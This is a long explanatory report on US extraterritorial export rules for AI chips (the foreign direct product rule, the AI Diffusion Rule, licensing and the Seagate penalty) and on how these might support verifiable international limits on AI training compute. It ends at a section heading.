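# Extraterritorial Export Rules and International Limits on AI Training Compute

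## What is a verifiable limit on AI training, and why look to export law for one?

States use export control law to decide which goods may leave their territory, who may receive them and for what purpose. Since October 2022 the United States has applied it broadly to the processors that train large artificial intelligence models, and it claims authority over many of those processors even when a foreign company makes them in one country and sells them in another. Over the same period, researchers have proposed verifiable international limits on the largest AI training projects, meaning that each participating country could check whether the others were complying. Both efforts depend on the same hardware. Training at the largest scale takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which only a handful of companies can make.

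### Training runs and their size

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. The developer passes text or other data through a network of adjustable numbers, compares the network's predictions with the data, and changes the numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. This cycle repeats an enormous number of times. Nearly all of the computation is multiplication and addition, so researchers measure a run by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. This total is different from a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second.

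The count depends on conventions. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes figures from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, includes both a model's initial training and its later fine-tuning, counts a combined multiply-and-add as two operations, and does not adjust for the precision of the numbers. An agreement would have to settle each point, since a party that counted every multiply-and-add as one operation would halve its declared total.

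OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018, took about 1.8×10^19 operations to train, according to *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026). GPT-4 took about 2.1×10^25 in 2023, and GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 in 2026. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at roughly 5×10^26, though that entry probably predates GPT-6 Astra. The trend is clearer than any single figure, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. At that pace, frontier training runs would reach a threshold set ten times above today's largest run in about seventeen months.

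Outsiders often have to estimate training compute. They can multiply the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run and an assumed rate of use, or calculate the operations from the model's design and the volume of data. Epoch AI's *AI Models* grades these estimates by uncertainty. "Confident" figures should be right within a factor of 3, "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. A "likely" estimate of 5×10^26 operations therefore covers anything from 5×10^25 to 5×10^27. That range is narrow enough for plotting a trend over a decade but too wide to establish whether a particular developer crossed a threshold of 10^26.

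An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of these operations in parallel and is powerful enough for governments to control its export. Analysts often use Nvidia's H100, from 2022, as a yardstick and express other hardware in H100-equivalents. US export rules grade chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of about 16,000. It runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes the general pattern that halving numerical precision roughly doubles a chip's throughput. Multiplying by bit length cancels this effect, which would otherwise make a chip's score depend on the number format the regulator picked.

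### Three things a rule might limit

Total processing performance (TPP) measures the peak performance of one chip, while a training run uses many chips over many weeks. A government that wants to restrain training can set a numerical limit on the chips someone owns, the computing capacity available to a customer, or the computation used in one run. These quantities can vary independently more easily than it may seem.

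Owned chips are the simplest to count because they are physical objects with a maker and a buyer. But much of the world's AI hardware belongs to companies that rent it out, and a cap on the chips a developer owns would miss everything it rents. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the operating supply at that date, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts the combined share of the five best-resourced developers at probably under half. Epoch AI now tracks ownership and use in separate datasets, and launched the one on use with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

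A limit on available capacity closes that gap by counting the operations per second a customer can use, whoever owns the machines. The United States briefly had a reporting duty of this kind under Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and revoked by a later order in January 2025. It covered cloud providers hosting clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second with network links above 100 gigabits per second (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A cluster exactly at that speed would complete 10^26 operations in about twelve days at full use and about thirty times as many in a year, so a capacity limit caps the size of a training run only if there is also a limit on its duration.

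Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. A run of 10^27 operations would take about 290 days on 100,000 H100s operating at 40% of their peak speed, a plausible rate for a well-run cluster. At the same rate, it would take about 19 days on 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the estimated size of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre. A rule on chip numbers would treat these two cases very differently, even though the computation is identical.

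Limiting the computation in each run avoids this and comes closest to what most proposals are meant to restrain. The European Union's AI Act works this way, with extra duties for general-purpose models whose training exceeds 10^25 operations. But inspectors can't determine that figure by looking at a building or sales records. It is also unclear what counts as part of a run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t* compares only the final training runs in its title. With the preceding experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more computation in total than GPT-4.5. A developer under a strict per-run cap would have reason to move work into such experiments, or to split one large project into several smaller ones.

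### What makes a limit verifiable

A verifiable limit needs a number, a party bound by it, a way to check compliance, and a response to violations. Existing compute thresholds have the number and usually the party, but they lack a way to check compliance. Ansari reviewed the approaches of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that they rely on figures from developers. None had an independent technical means of confirming that a reported total was accurate or that a developer had disclosed every relevant run.

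That may be tolerable within one country, where a regulator can subpoena records and prosecute a company for lying, but not between rival states. If a government holds back its own developers while a rival secretly continues, it accepts a disadvantage and may reduce the danger very little. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat this fear as the main reason an agreement on AI would need verification. They say the checks should work even against a state determined to hide a violation, without exposing the inspected country's models, data and code.

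Baker and colleagues divide verification into checks on computation that a party declares and checks on computation that it does not. Suppose a country accepts a ceiling of 10^26 operations and reports one run of 8×10^25 at a named data centre. Inspectors would first have to confirm that the run happened as reported, including its size. They would then have to account for the rest of the data centre's capacity, because the same chips could have been used for an undeclared run the following month. Finally, they would need reason to believe that the country had no hidden data centre elsewhere and no scattered collection of chips large enough to matter. If this last check failed, even a perfect audit of the declared run would do little to show that the country had kept to the ceiling.

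An agreement has to provide a response to obstruction as well as to proven violations, since a country with something to hide may turn inspectors away. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear non-proliferation, where other countries can presume a violation from a refusal to cooperate, and suggest that an agreement could define the refusal itself as a procedural breach. They also caution that proving a model was trained with fewer than a given number of operations does not establish that the model is safe. Inspections therefore cannot settle whether a particular ceiling serves its purpose.

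### The supply chain and its narrow points

Drawing on earlier work, Ansari argues that a limit on AI training can be based on computing hardware because compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, sellers can withhold chips from a buyer, and the number of operations used in training can serve as a rough measure of a model's capability. Data and algorithms are harder to withhold because anyone who has a copy can make another.

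Excludability comes from the chip industry's reliance on a few equipment makers. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Chip factories also need equipment to deposit, etch and inspect thin layers of material. The market for this equipment is somewhat less concentrated, but a few firms lead it, notably Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

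These machines go to chip factories, and the most important of those for AI chips belong to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). According to Epoch AI, TSMC makes nearly all of the world's AI chips, including those that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design. Most of its plants are in Taiwan, though it is investing in Arizona, Japan and Germany. TSMC joins each processor to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that is the most expensive component of the finished product. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of this memory. In late 2025 its supply was perhaps the tightest constraint on world production of AI chips.

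Design is the least concentrated stage, although one company still dominates it. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had supplied about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by the five largest designers, and its chips provided over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Entry is slow. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes design as taking a year or longer at companies with tens of thousands of employees. The designer then sends the finished design to the factory as a set of files. China's Huawei supplied about 6% of AI chips in 2025 through a separate manufacturing chain, which it developed after US controls restricted its access to TSMC.

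A regulator could supervise perhaps a dozen large suppliers more easily than the thousands of organisations that buy AI chips, which are spread across dozens of countries, many of them beyond its reach. The suppliers keep sales records and have a great deal to lose, and their customers have few alternatives. Restricting a supplier's sales also limits companies further down the chain. For example, a factory that cannot buy ASML's machines cannot easily make leading chips for any designer.

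Rapid growth in computing power also helps such a regulator. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. If that rate holds, about three-fifths of all the capacity ever sold will always be less than a year old. A rule on new sales would therefore cover most of the world's stock within a year or so, even if it exempted every older chip. Developers also eventually stop training frontier models on older chips. The median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years.

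Control over suppliers gives the most leverage against countries that have less computing power to begin with. Since 2022, about 72% of global AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that China is more exposed than the United States to disruption in the semiconductor supply chain. This leverage may also fade. Ansari argues that the period in which concentrated manufacturing makes hardware controls workable is already narrowing, and Chinese substitutes for US technology are one reason to take the warning seriously.

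### Export licences and conduct abroad

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) list the civilian and dual-use goods that need one, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, decides on applications. The exporter describes the item, the quantity, the buyer and the intended use. BIS can approve the sale, refuse it, or approve it on conditions, such as a ban on resale or a duty to report. A company that ships without a licence, or breaks the terms of one, risks fines, criminal prosecution and the loss of its right to trade in US goods. The licence requirement applies to the movement of a controlled item, so a data centre in Texas that buys AI chips for its own use needs no export licence, however large a model it trains.

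States ordinarily make law for their own territory and nationals. When a state applies its law to people, goods or conduct elsewhere, it exercises extraterritorial jurisdiction. The main American example for chips is the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), which brings some foreign-made goods under US export law because US technology, software or equipment was used to make them. Writing such a rule is much easier than enforcing it. US officials cannot search a warehouse in Malaysia or arrest a manager in Taiwan without the consent of the government there. They can act at home, by cutting a foreign company off from American machines, software and customers. If a chipmaker's factory would stop without American equipment, that threat may be enough to make it comply. But the threat does not give the US government a right to enter the company's data centre and inspect the computers.

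Export law seems to meet two of the four requirements of a verifiable limit. It sets numerical performance thresholds for chips, and it has a strong response to a breach, since a violator can lose access to the next generation of hardware. However, it usually binds a seller rather than whoever trains the model, which is the party a training limit needs to bind. Its means of checking compliance are weaker still. In Ansari's account, US chip controls depend on someone being able to confirm how a buyer uses chips after the sale, detect their movement through third countries, and stop restricted customers from renting equivalent computing power over a network. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

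There is still a case for starting from export controls. Haydn Belfield, whom Ansari quotes, calls the controls of 2022 and 2023 "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime" for advanced AI chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that if exporters could verify how foreign customers use their chips, governments might replace some blanket bans with sales on condition of inspection. Buyers would then get the hardware, and the seller's government would get information it now lacks about how the chips are used.

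Such a bargain would still leave the largest American training runs uninspected, and a country asked to limit its own training is unlikely to overlook that. The central question is therefore whether a law that one country made to deny chips to others can serve a limit that many countries accept and can check. That depends partly on engineering, because somebody has to be able to measure what the chips are doing, and as much on whether the United States would let its own data centres be measured.

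## How does the foreign direct product rule reach goods made abroad?

Under the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), the United States claims authority over certain goods made abroad, which can include AI chips moving between two foreign countries. The rule makes these goods "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations), but it does not determine whether a particular sale needs a licence. Other parts of the regulations set licence requirements according to the item, the destination, the buyer and the use. Many sales of goods that are subject to the EAR need no licence.

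BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists the ways goods become subject to the regulations. Everything in the United States is covered, including goods in transit between foreign countries, and so is everything of US origin, wherever it is. Most AI chips fall into neither group, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan, often for American designers. Foreign-made goods like these come under the regulations because of what they contain or how they were made.

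### Counting American content

Under the de minimis rule, a company outside the United States divides the value of the controlled American parts and bundled software in its product by the product's total value. If the share is 10% or less, the product can go to any country without becoming subject to the EAR. If it is between 10% and 25%, the product stays outside the EAR unless it is going to one of a few embargoed countries, such as Iran. Suppose a Taiwanese company builds a $200,000 industrial machine with $40,000 of controlled American parts. The share is 20%, so US law covers a sale to Iran but not one to Brazil. With $60,000 of controlled American parts, the share is 30% and US law covers both.

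For some goods there is no minimum share of US-origin content. Certain advanced chipmaking machines are subject to the EAR when shipped to China if they contain even one US-origin chip of a listed type. The November 2026 rule, which covers data centres abroad that serve Chinese and certain other customers, also removes the minimum for US-origin AI chips built into a foreign product for such a data centre.

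The FDPR depends on the technology, software and machines used to make a chip, not on the value of its American parts. A chip with no American parts can therefore still be subject to the EAR.

### The test

The FDPR covers an item only if it meets three conditions, which concern the product, the American inputs used to make it, and its destination or end user.

The regulations sort products by codes called Export Control Classification Numbers. Advanced AI chips, for example, have the code 3A090, and computers that contain them have 4A090. Some versions of the FDPR cover only products with certain codes, while others cover any product that meets the remaining conditions.

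A product can meet the input condition in two ways. It can be the "direct product" of listed American technology or software, which BIS's *Foreign "Direct Product" Rules* (2024) defines as the immediate product of using them. For example, a chip designed with listed American software could qualify. It can also come from a factory that is itself such a direct product, or that has a "major component" that is.

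The major component clause gives the rule most of its reach. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. In a 2020 rule, the agency took "essential" to cover any listed equipment involved in any stage of production, so one machine on a long production line is enough. A machine that an American company builds in Singapore from listed American technology counts just as one built in California would. The finished product doesn't have to contain anything from the machine.

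The condition on destination or end user varies most between versions of the rule. Some versions apply to shipments to listed countries, while others apply when a company has "knowledge" that a named organisation is involved or that the item will serve a particular use. Sellers cannot just take a customer's word for this and must look into warning signs, which BIS calls red flags, that a shipment may be intended for a forbidden user, use or place.

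### How the versions multiplied

The United States adopted the first version of the rule in 1959 to stop companies from using American technology to make strategically sensitive goods abroad and then selling them to hostile states. It changed little over the next six decades. Its successor, the national security version, is narrow. It applies only when the American technology is sensitive enough that the recipient must give a written assurance about it, the foreign product is itself on the control list for national security reasons, and the destination is a listed country.

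BIS made the FDPR much broader when it applied the rule to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. In May 2019 it put Huawei on the Entity List, its list of organisations to which exports need a licence that is often refused. The listing covered only goods that were already subject to the EAR, and many of the components Huawei bought abroad were not. In May 2020 BIS extended the FDPR to foreign goods that Huawei or its affiliates had produced or designed, such as chips made to Huawei's specifications, whether or not the goods were on the control list. After public commenters pointed out ways Huawei could still obtain goods made with American technology, BIS issued a wider version in August that was not limited to Huawei's own products and designs. Any foreign product made with the listed technology became subject to the EAR if Huawei was the purchaser, the end user or another party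 to the transaction, or if the product was going into equipment that Huawei made or ordered.

At that point the versions were scattered across the regulations, and the one for Huawei was in a footnote to the Entity List. A rule in the Federal Register (2022) gathered them into a single section, § 734.9. Lawyers still identify each Entity List version by the footnote that marks the companies it applies to. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, BIS added versions for Russia and Belarus.

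BIS then extended the FDPR to AI chips in October 2022. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that the agency needed new versions of the rule because manufacturers outside the United States made many of the advanced chips it had just controlled. BIS wrote one version for advanced computing items and another for supercomputers, both aimed at China. It also widened an Entity List version, now known as Footnote 4.

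In December 2024 BIS extended the rule to high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines. It put the memory under the same code as AI chips, so the advanced computing version of the rule now covers memory that South Korean companies make with listed American equipment. It also wrote two versions of the rule for chipmaking machines, with exemptions for some allied countries. One covers shipments of specified advanced machines to China and other arms-embargoed countries. The other, Footnote 5, covers a wider range of machines for designated companies.

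The versions of the rule for chipmaking machines reach one step further. They can cover a foreign machine merely because it contains a chip from a factory with a major component derived from American technology. For instance, a Taiwanese factory might use an inspection tool derived from American technology to make a simple control chip, which a Japanese company then installs in an etching machine. If the etching machine is of a listed type and bound for China, it is subject to the EAR. Modern chipmaking machines all contain chips, and few chip factories operate without American equipment, so a foreign manufacturer would find it very hard to design a machine that avoids the rule.

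The table lists the versions in § 734.9 as they stand after the November 2026 rule. Another version, for AI model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), lost its purpose when that rule removed the weights' classification code.

| Version | Foreign-made products covered | Destination, user or use |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Items controlled for national security reasons | Listed countries, including China and Russia |
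| Spacecraft | Spacecraft and related items | Listed countries, including China and Russia |
| Military items | Items in the "600 series" of military goods | Listed countries, including China and Russia |
| Entity List, Footnote 1 | Any product | Huawei and other companies marked with the footnote |
| Entity List, Footnote 4 | Any product | Companies marked with the footnote |
| Entity List, Footnote 5 | Many kinds of chipmaking equipment | Companies marked with the footnote, and advanced chip factories in China and other arms-embargoed countries |
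| Russia and Belarus | Items on the control list and some other goods | Russia, Belarus and occupied Crimea |
| Russian and Belarusian military users | Any product | Companies marked with Footnote 3 |
| Advanced computing | AI chips, computers containing them and related technology | Anywhere in the world |
| Supercomputer | Any product | Use in or for a supercomputer in China |
| Iran | Many listed items and some other goods | Iran or its government |
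| Chipmaking equipment | Specified advanced machines | China and other arms-embargoed countries |

The advanced computing version, § 734.9(h), covers only AI chips and closely related products, but it applies to any buyer anywhere. The Entity List versions cover almost anything made with the listed technology, provided that a company marked with Footnote 1 or 4 is involved. For a limit on training, § 734.9(h) is the more useful model because it covers the relevant hardware regardless of who owns it. The Entity List versions are better suited to punishing a company that breaks a limit, since they can cut it off from nearly all the electronics it buys.

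In December 2024, Section 734.9(h) still applied only to certain groups of countries, excluding some allies, and to companies anywhere with headquarters or a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule extended it to items "destined to any location worldwide", according to the text reproduced in the online policy archive AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule and rescinded most of it in November 2026 but kept the worldwide scope, which the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as a major development.

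A worldwide scope makes little immediate difference to a sale that needs no licence, but it makes new restrictions easier to impose. BIS already claims authority over nearly every advanced AI chip made with American equipment, so it can require a licence for sales to a new country, or for a new use, without first widening the FDPR.

The Entity List versions may soon widen too. A September 2025 rule would extend them to any foreign company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by marked companies. BIS suspended that rule for a year in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

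### Following one chip

Suppose a Canadian company designs an AI chip about as fast as Nvidia's H100, using no American design software. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, and the Canadian company sells it to a cloud provider in Malaysia.

A data-centre chip of that performance has the code 3A090, so it is within the product scope of § 734.9(h). TSMC's production line includes deposition and etching machines from American suppliers. If even one of those machines was made with listed American technology, it is a major component of the factory and the chip meets the input condition. The destination condition covers the whole world, so a shipment to Malaysia meets it. The chip is therefore subject to the EAR, although it may contain no American parts and no American company is a party to the sale.

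Whether the sale needs a licence depends on other rules. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule restored licence requirements for the country groups, including China's, that had them before the AI Diffusion Rule. It also extended them to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil on the grounds of diversion risk. The Canadian company therefore needs a US licence to sell to its Malaysian customer. If the customer were headquartered in the United States, the company would not need a licence but would have to report the shipment.

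If the customer were German, the chip would be subject to the EAR but would ordinarily need no licence, because Germany is in none of the country groups concerned. The seller would still need one if it knew the chip was going to a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The German customer could not pass the chip on freely. Sending it to Malaysia would count as a re-export and could need a licence, and selling it to another company in Germany would count as an in-country transfer, which the regulations define as a change of user or use within one foreign country.

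Chips also cross borders before anyone sells them, often because one company makes the silicon and another packages it. A licence exception still in force after the November 2026 changes lets private companies move AI chips for production or temporary storage without a separate licence if the final customers are outside China and other arms-embargoed countries. Companies that use it must count the controlled items entering and leaving each facility and update their records at least every six months. Those records would help anyone trying to account for the world's supply of AI chips, but the exception requires companies only to keep them.

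### What foundries must presume

The example assumes that everyone knows what the chip is, but a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, may not know. A customer that wants to evade the controls has an incentive to describe a data-centre processor as something harmless.

Since January 2025, BIS has required foundries that want to ship certain advanced logic chips to presume that the chips fall under 3A090.a, the code for the chips it controls most tightly, and that the designer intends them for data centres. The same presumption applies to companies that package and test chips for others. It does not apply if BIS has approved or authorised the designer. For chips from any other designer, the foundry or packager must either overcome the presumption by one of the routes in the regulations or treat the chips as controlled and obtain a licence wherever the destination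 requires one.

The November 2026 rule closed some of those routes. The routes that remain open depend on where the designer is located or where its parent company is headquartered. BIS says in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it reduced the options for designers in places that need a licence to receive advanced AI chips. The Canadian designer in the example should therefore have more ways to satisfy TSMC than a Malaysian competitor would. BIS also expects foreign foundries to investigate their customers' ownership, including indirect ownership or control from China.

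The presumption requires an unfamiliar designer to establish what its chip is before the chip leaves the factory. Without it, BIS would have to discover after the fact that a shipment contained AI chips and then show that the foundry had missed the signs. Because so few factories can make these chips, a regulator can learn who is designing them from a handful of companies, but it learns much less about who will eventually use them.

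### From an inspection machine to a $300 million penalty

The best-documented enforcement case under the FDPR concerned hard disk drives that Seagate sold to Huawei. Seagate, run from California and Singapore, had drive factories in China, Northern Ireland, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and the United States. BIS's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC and Seagate Singapore International Headquarters* traces the connection between American technology and the drives sold to Huawei.

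Seagate used a laser inspection machine from a supplier that the order calls Company One to find tiny pits, bumps and particles on the disks inside its drives. The machine was a direct product of listed American technology, and BIS considered it essential to production. It was therefore a major component of Seagate's factories, and the drives made there were subject to the EAR whenever Huawei was a party to the sale. The same was true of machines from Company Two, which Seagate used at plants in Northern Ireland, Thailand and the United States to etch and deposit thin layers of material for the parts that read and write data.

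Seagate was one of only three companies that could make hard disk drives, and the other two stopped selling to Huawei soon after the August 2020 rule. In September, Seagate's chief financial officer said the company saw no particular restriction on continuing to sell to Huawei. Within days Seagate was Huawei's only source of drives, and in December it signed a three-year cooperation agreement with Huawei. According to BIS, Seagate wrongly considered only the last stage of its manufacturing process, when the rule required it to consider every stage.

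In January 2021, Company Two, a Seagate supplier, warned Seagate that its etching and deposition machines derived from listed American technology, and that using them to make goods for Huawei would trigger the licence requirement. Seagate kept selling to Huawei, and between January and September 2021 it approved temporary credit lines for the company worth more than $1 billion in total. By the time the sales ended on 29 September 2021, Seagate had sent Huawei about 7.4 million drives worth $1.1 billion, which BIS counted as 429 violations.

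When Seagate disclosed the charges, it maintained that the drives were not subject to the regulations, the South China Morning Post reported. In April 2023 it settled, admitting the conduct and agreeing to several years of audits and a $300 million penalty payable over five years. BIS (2023) called the penalty the largest standalone administrative penalty in its history. The agency also imposed but suspended a five-year denial order, which would cut Seagate off from trade in goods subject to the EAR.

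The case shows how far into a production process BIS is prepared to apply the rule. Because Seagate settled, no court had to decide whether a machine that inspects disks is a major component of a drive factory. Seagate was also a relatively easy target for extraterritorial enforcement because it had managers and assets in California. A penalty against a company with no managers or assets in the United States would have been stronger evidence of the rule's power abroad.

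### Why foreign companies comply

The behaviour of Seagate's peers is better evidence on that point. STMicroelectronics, a European chipmaker, told investors that it had stopped all shipments to Huawei from 15 September 2020. South Korea's SK Hynix applied for a US licence, and Taiwan's Macronix also sought relief from Washington. Japanese chipmakers, including Sony and Kioxia, looked for other customers to replace their lost sales. This all happened more than two years before BIS penalised Seagate, so the companies cannot have been reacting to that penalty. However, BIS assembled the list to show how isolated Seagate was, and it does not cover smaller suppliers that may have continued unnoticed.

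Fines explain only part of this compliance. The Seagate penalty was more than twice BIS's estimate of the company's net profit from the sales, and about 27% of their value. If a company risked only a fine of that size, it could still expect to profit on average if it thought the chance of a penalty was below about one in two. Selling also becomes more tempting as competitors withdraw. Huawei's spending on Seagate drives rose from under $400 million in 2019 to about $600 million in 2020. Managers also personally risk criminal prosecution, mainly if they live in the United States or travel there.

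Losing American supplies is a greater threat to a manufacturer. BIS can issue a denial order against a foreign company or add it to the Entity List without a foreign court. American suppliers must then stop selling to the company or seek a licence, which could cost a chip factory far more than any one customer is worth. In the November 2026 rule, BIS again warns that it will consider Entity List designations and temporary export bans for foreign persons involved in evasion.

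Suppliers do some of the enforcement themselves, as Company Two did in its letter to Seagate. BIS publishes a model certificate that lets a supplier state whether an item would become subject to the EAR if it went to certain destinations or users. The certificate is voluntary and does not replace a company's own checks, but it helps buyers several steps down the chain, who could hardly investigate every machine in every factory that contributed to a product. BIS can also notify a company directly that particular foreign goods are subject to the EAR. An official may give this notice orally but must follow it with written notice within two working days.

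These pressures depend on what a company still has to lose. TSMC needs American equipment and sells to American customers, so it has strong reasons to obey even when a sale takes place entirely outside the United States. A Chinese manufacturer that is already on the Entity List and is replacing American machines with domestic ones has much less reason to obey.

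## Have export rules ever been tied to amounts of computing power?

When the United States first controlled AI chips in October 2022, whether an export needed a licence depended on each chip's performance and destination, not on the number of chips. A Swiss company could import ten thousand AI chips without a licence, while a Chinese company needed one to import a single chip. BIS reasoned that Chinese military and intelligence services could use even small quantities.

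A limit on training requires a way to add up the computing power of many chips. Since January 2025, BIS has issued three rules that take quantity into account, and two of them limit the combined total processing performance (TPP) of all the chips concerned. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so dividing one of these totals by 15,800 gives the equivalent number of H100s.

### Allocations for countries and companies

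BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule five days before President Biden left office and gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that training the most advanced models takes very large clusters of chips, so a government can influence who trains them by controlling where those clusters go. The rule required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed that requirement to different degrees for different countries.

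Companies from the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could receive chips within that group without a licence if they signed a certificate. The certificate included a promise not to rent companies from outside the group enough computing power to train a closed model with 10^26 operations. Once a buyer's orders reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, the seller had to send the certificate to BIS.

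BIS kept its presumption of denial for China and other arms-embargoed countries, meaning that it normally refuses applications. Every other country, including India, Switzerland and Poland, received an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to 50,000 H100s. BIS would normally approve licences until a country used up its allocation and refuse them after that. It could double the allocation for a government that gave suitable security assurances.

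A buyer in one of these countries could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence if the seller notified BIS. This weakened the national allocation, because BIS planned to count only licensed sales towards it. Thirty buyers using the full exception could have imported more computing power in one year than their country's allocation for all three years. BIS also planned to stop counting chips that owners had lost, damaged, moved or resold, so it would have needed a way to confirm that a missing chip was really gone. The law firm Freshfields' *AI Models, Chips, and Data Centers Targeted by Expansive US Export Control* (2025) found it unclear how BIS would apply the caps or divide them among the different kinds of authorised export.

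Data-centre operators could get much more if BIS approved their security. An approved operator could install chips up to a ceiling in each country. That ceiling rose from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 to 5.064 billion (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027. Each operator had its own ceiling, separate from the national allocation, so two approved operators in India could have had 640,000 H100s between them by 2027.

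BIS set these ceilings about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. No other US export rule has come as close to a limit that changes with the computing power used for the most advanced models. But BIS based the schedule on a forecast, published figures only up to 2027, and planned a review each year.

Operators from the United States and the allied countries could instead apply for a single approval to build in most of the world. They could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American operators also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put up to 70,000 of them in India. If the company doubled its computing power, that limit would also double, because the percentages restricted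 where it could build without capping its total.

### Model weights as an export

The AI Diffusion Rule also included a control based on the size of a training run. BIS created a new code, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The total included fine-tuning but not data collection and preparation. BIS considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

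Sending these weights to another country required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse for countries outside the allied group. Customers abroad could still use the model over a network, because they would not receive the weights.

To cover models trained abroad, BIS wrote a new version of the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) that treated a data centre as a kind of factory. If controlled AI chips were a major component of the data centre, the weights it produced were subject to US export law. Suppose a French company had trained a closed model in Marseille with 2×10^26 operations, using Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. The chips would have been subject to US law because TSMC used American machines to make them, and the model would have been subject to it because it was trained on those chips. The French company could have sent the weights to a German company without a licence if the recipient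 met certain security conditions. It would have needed a US licence to send them to an Indian company, even if no American had worked on the model.

The threshold could also rise. BIS exempted published models and any closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best published one. No published model was known to have passed 10^26 operations at the time, but Freshfields expected the exemption to raise the threshold as open models improved. A rising threshold makes sense for a rule meant to protect secrets, since guarding a model does little good when anyone can download a better one. It would work poorly as an international ceiling, because a single laboratory could raise the limit for everyone by publishing a stronger model.

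Even this control required a licence for moving the weights, not for producing them. The French company could have trained a model of any size and run it in its own data centre without a licence.

BIS never applied either the allocations or the control on weights, having announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

### Sales to China, within a ratio

In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on selling certain chips to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS considers license applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory, matters because a processor that has to wait for data cannot work at full speed, and TPP does not reflect this delay. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X are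 below both limits.

The relaxed policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes it will deny a license if a seller ships the same chip to China from another country, or if a Chinese company wants it for a site in Malaysia. To qualify, chips made in Taiwan therefore have to pass through the United States first, where BIS has authority over them without relying on the FDPR.

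Before each shipment leaves, an independent American laboratory with no financial interest in any party to the sale must test a sample of the chips. The laboratory chooses the sample and checks that the chips match the application, including their processing performance, memory bandwidth and the speed of their connections to other chips. The tests can reveal that a seller has understated a chip's power, but they take place before the buyer has used the chip.

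The rule also caps total shipments of a product, such as the H200, to China and Macau at half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States, so the cap rises whenever American customers buy more. The seller must also certify that these exports will not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for American customers.

Applications must describe how the buyer will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. They must also list remote users located in, or with a parent company in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS therefore learns who the buyer expects to use the chips, but not what those users will train.

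### Renting instead of buying

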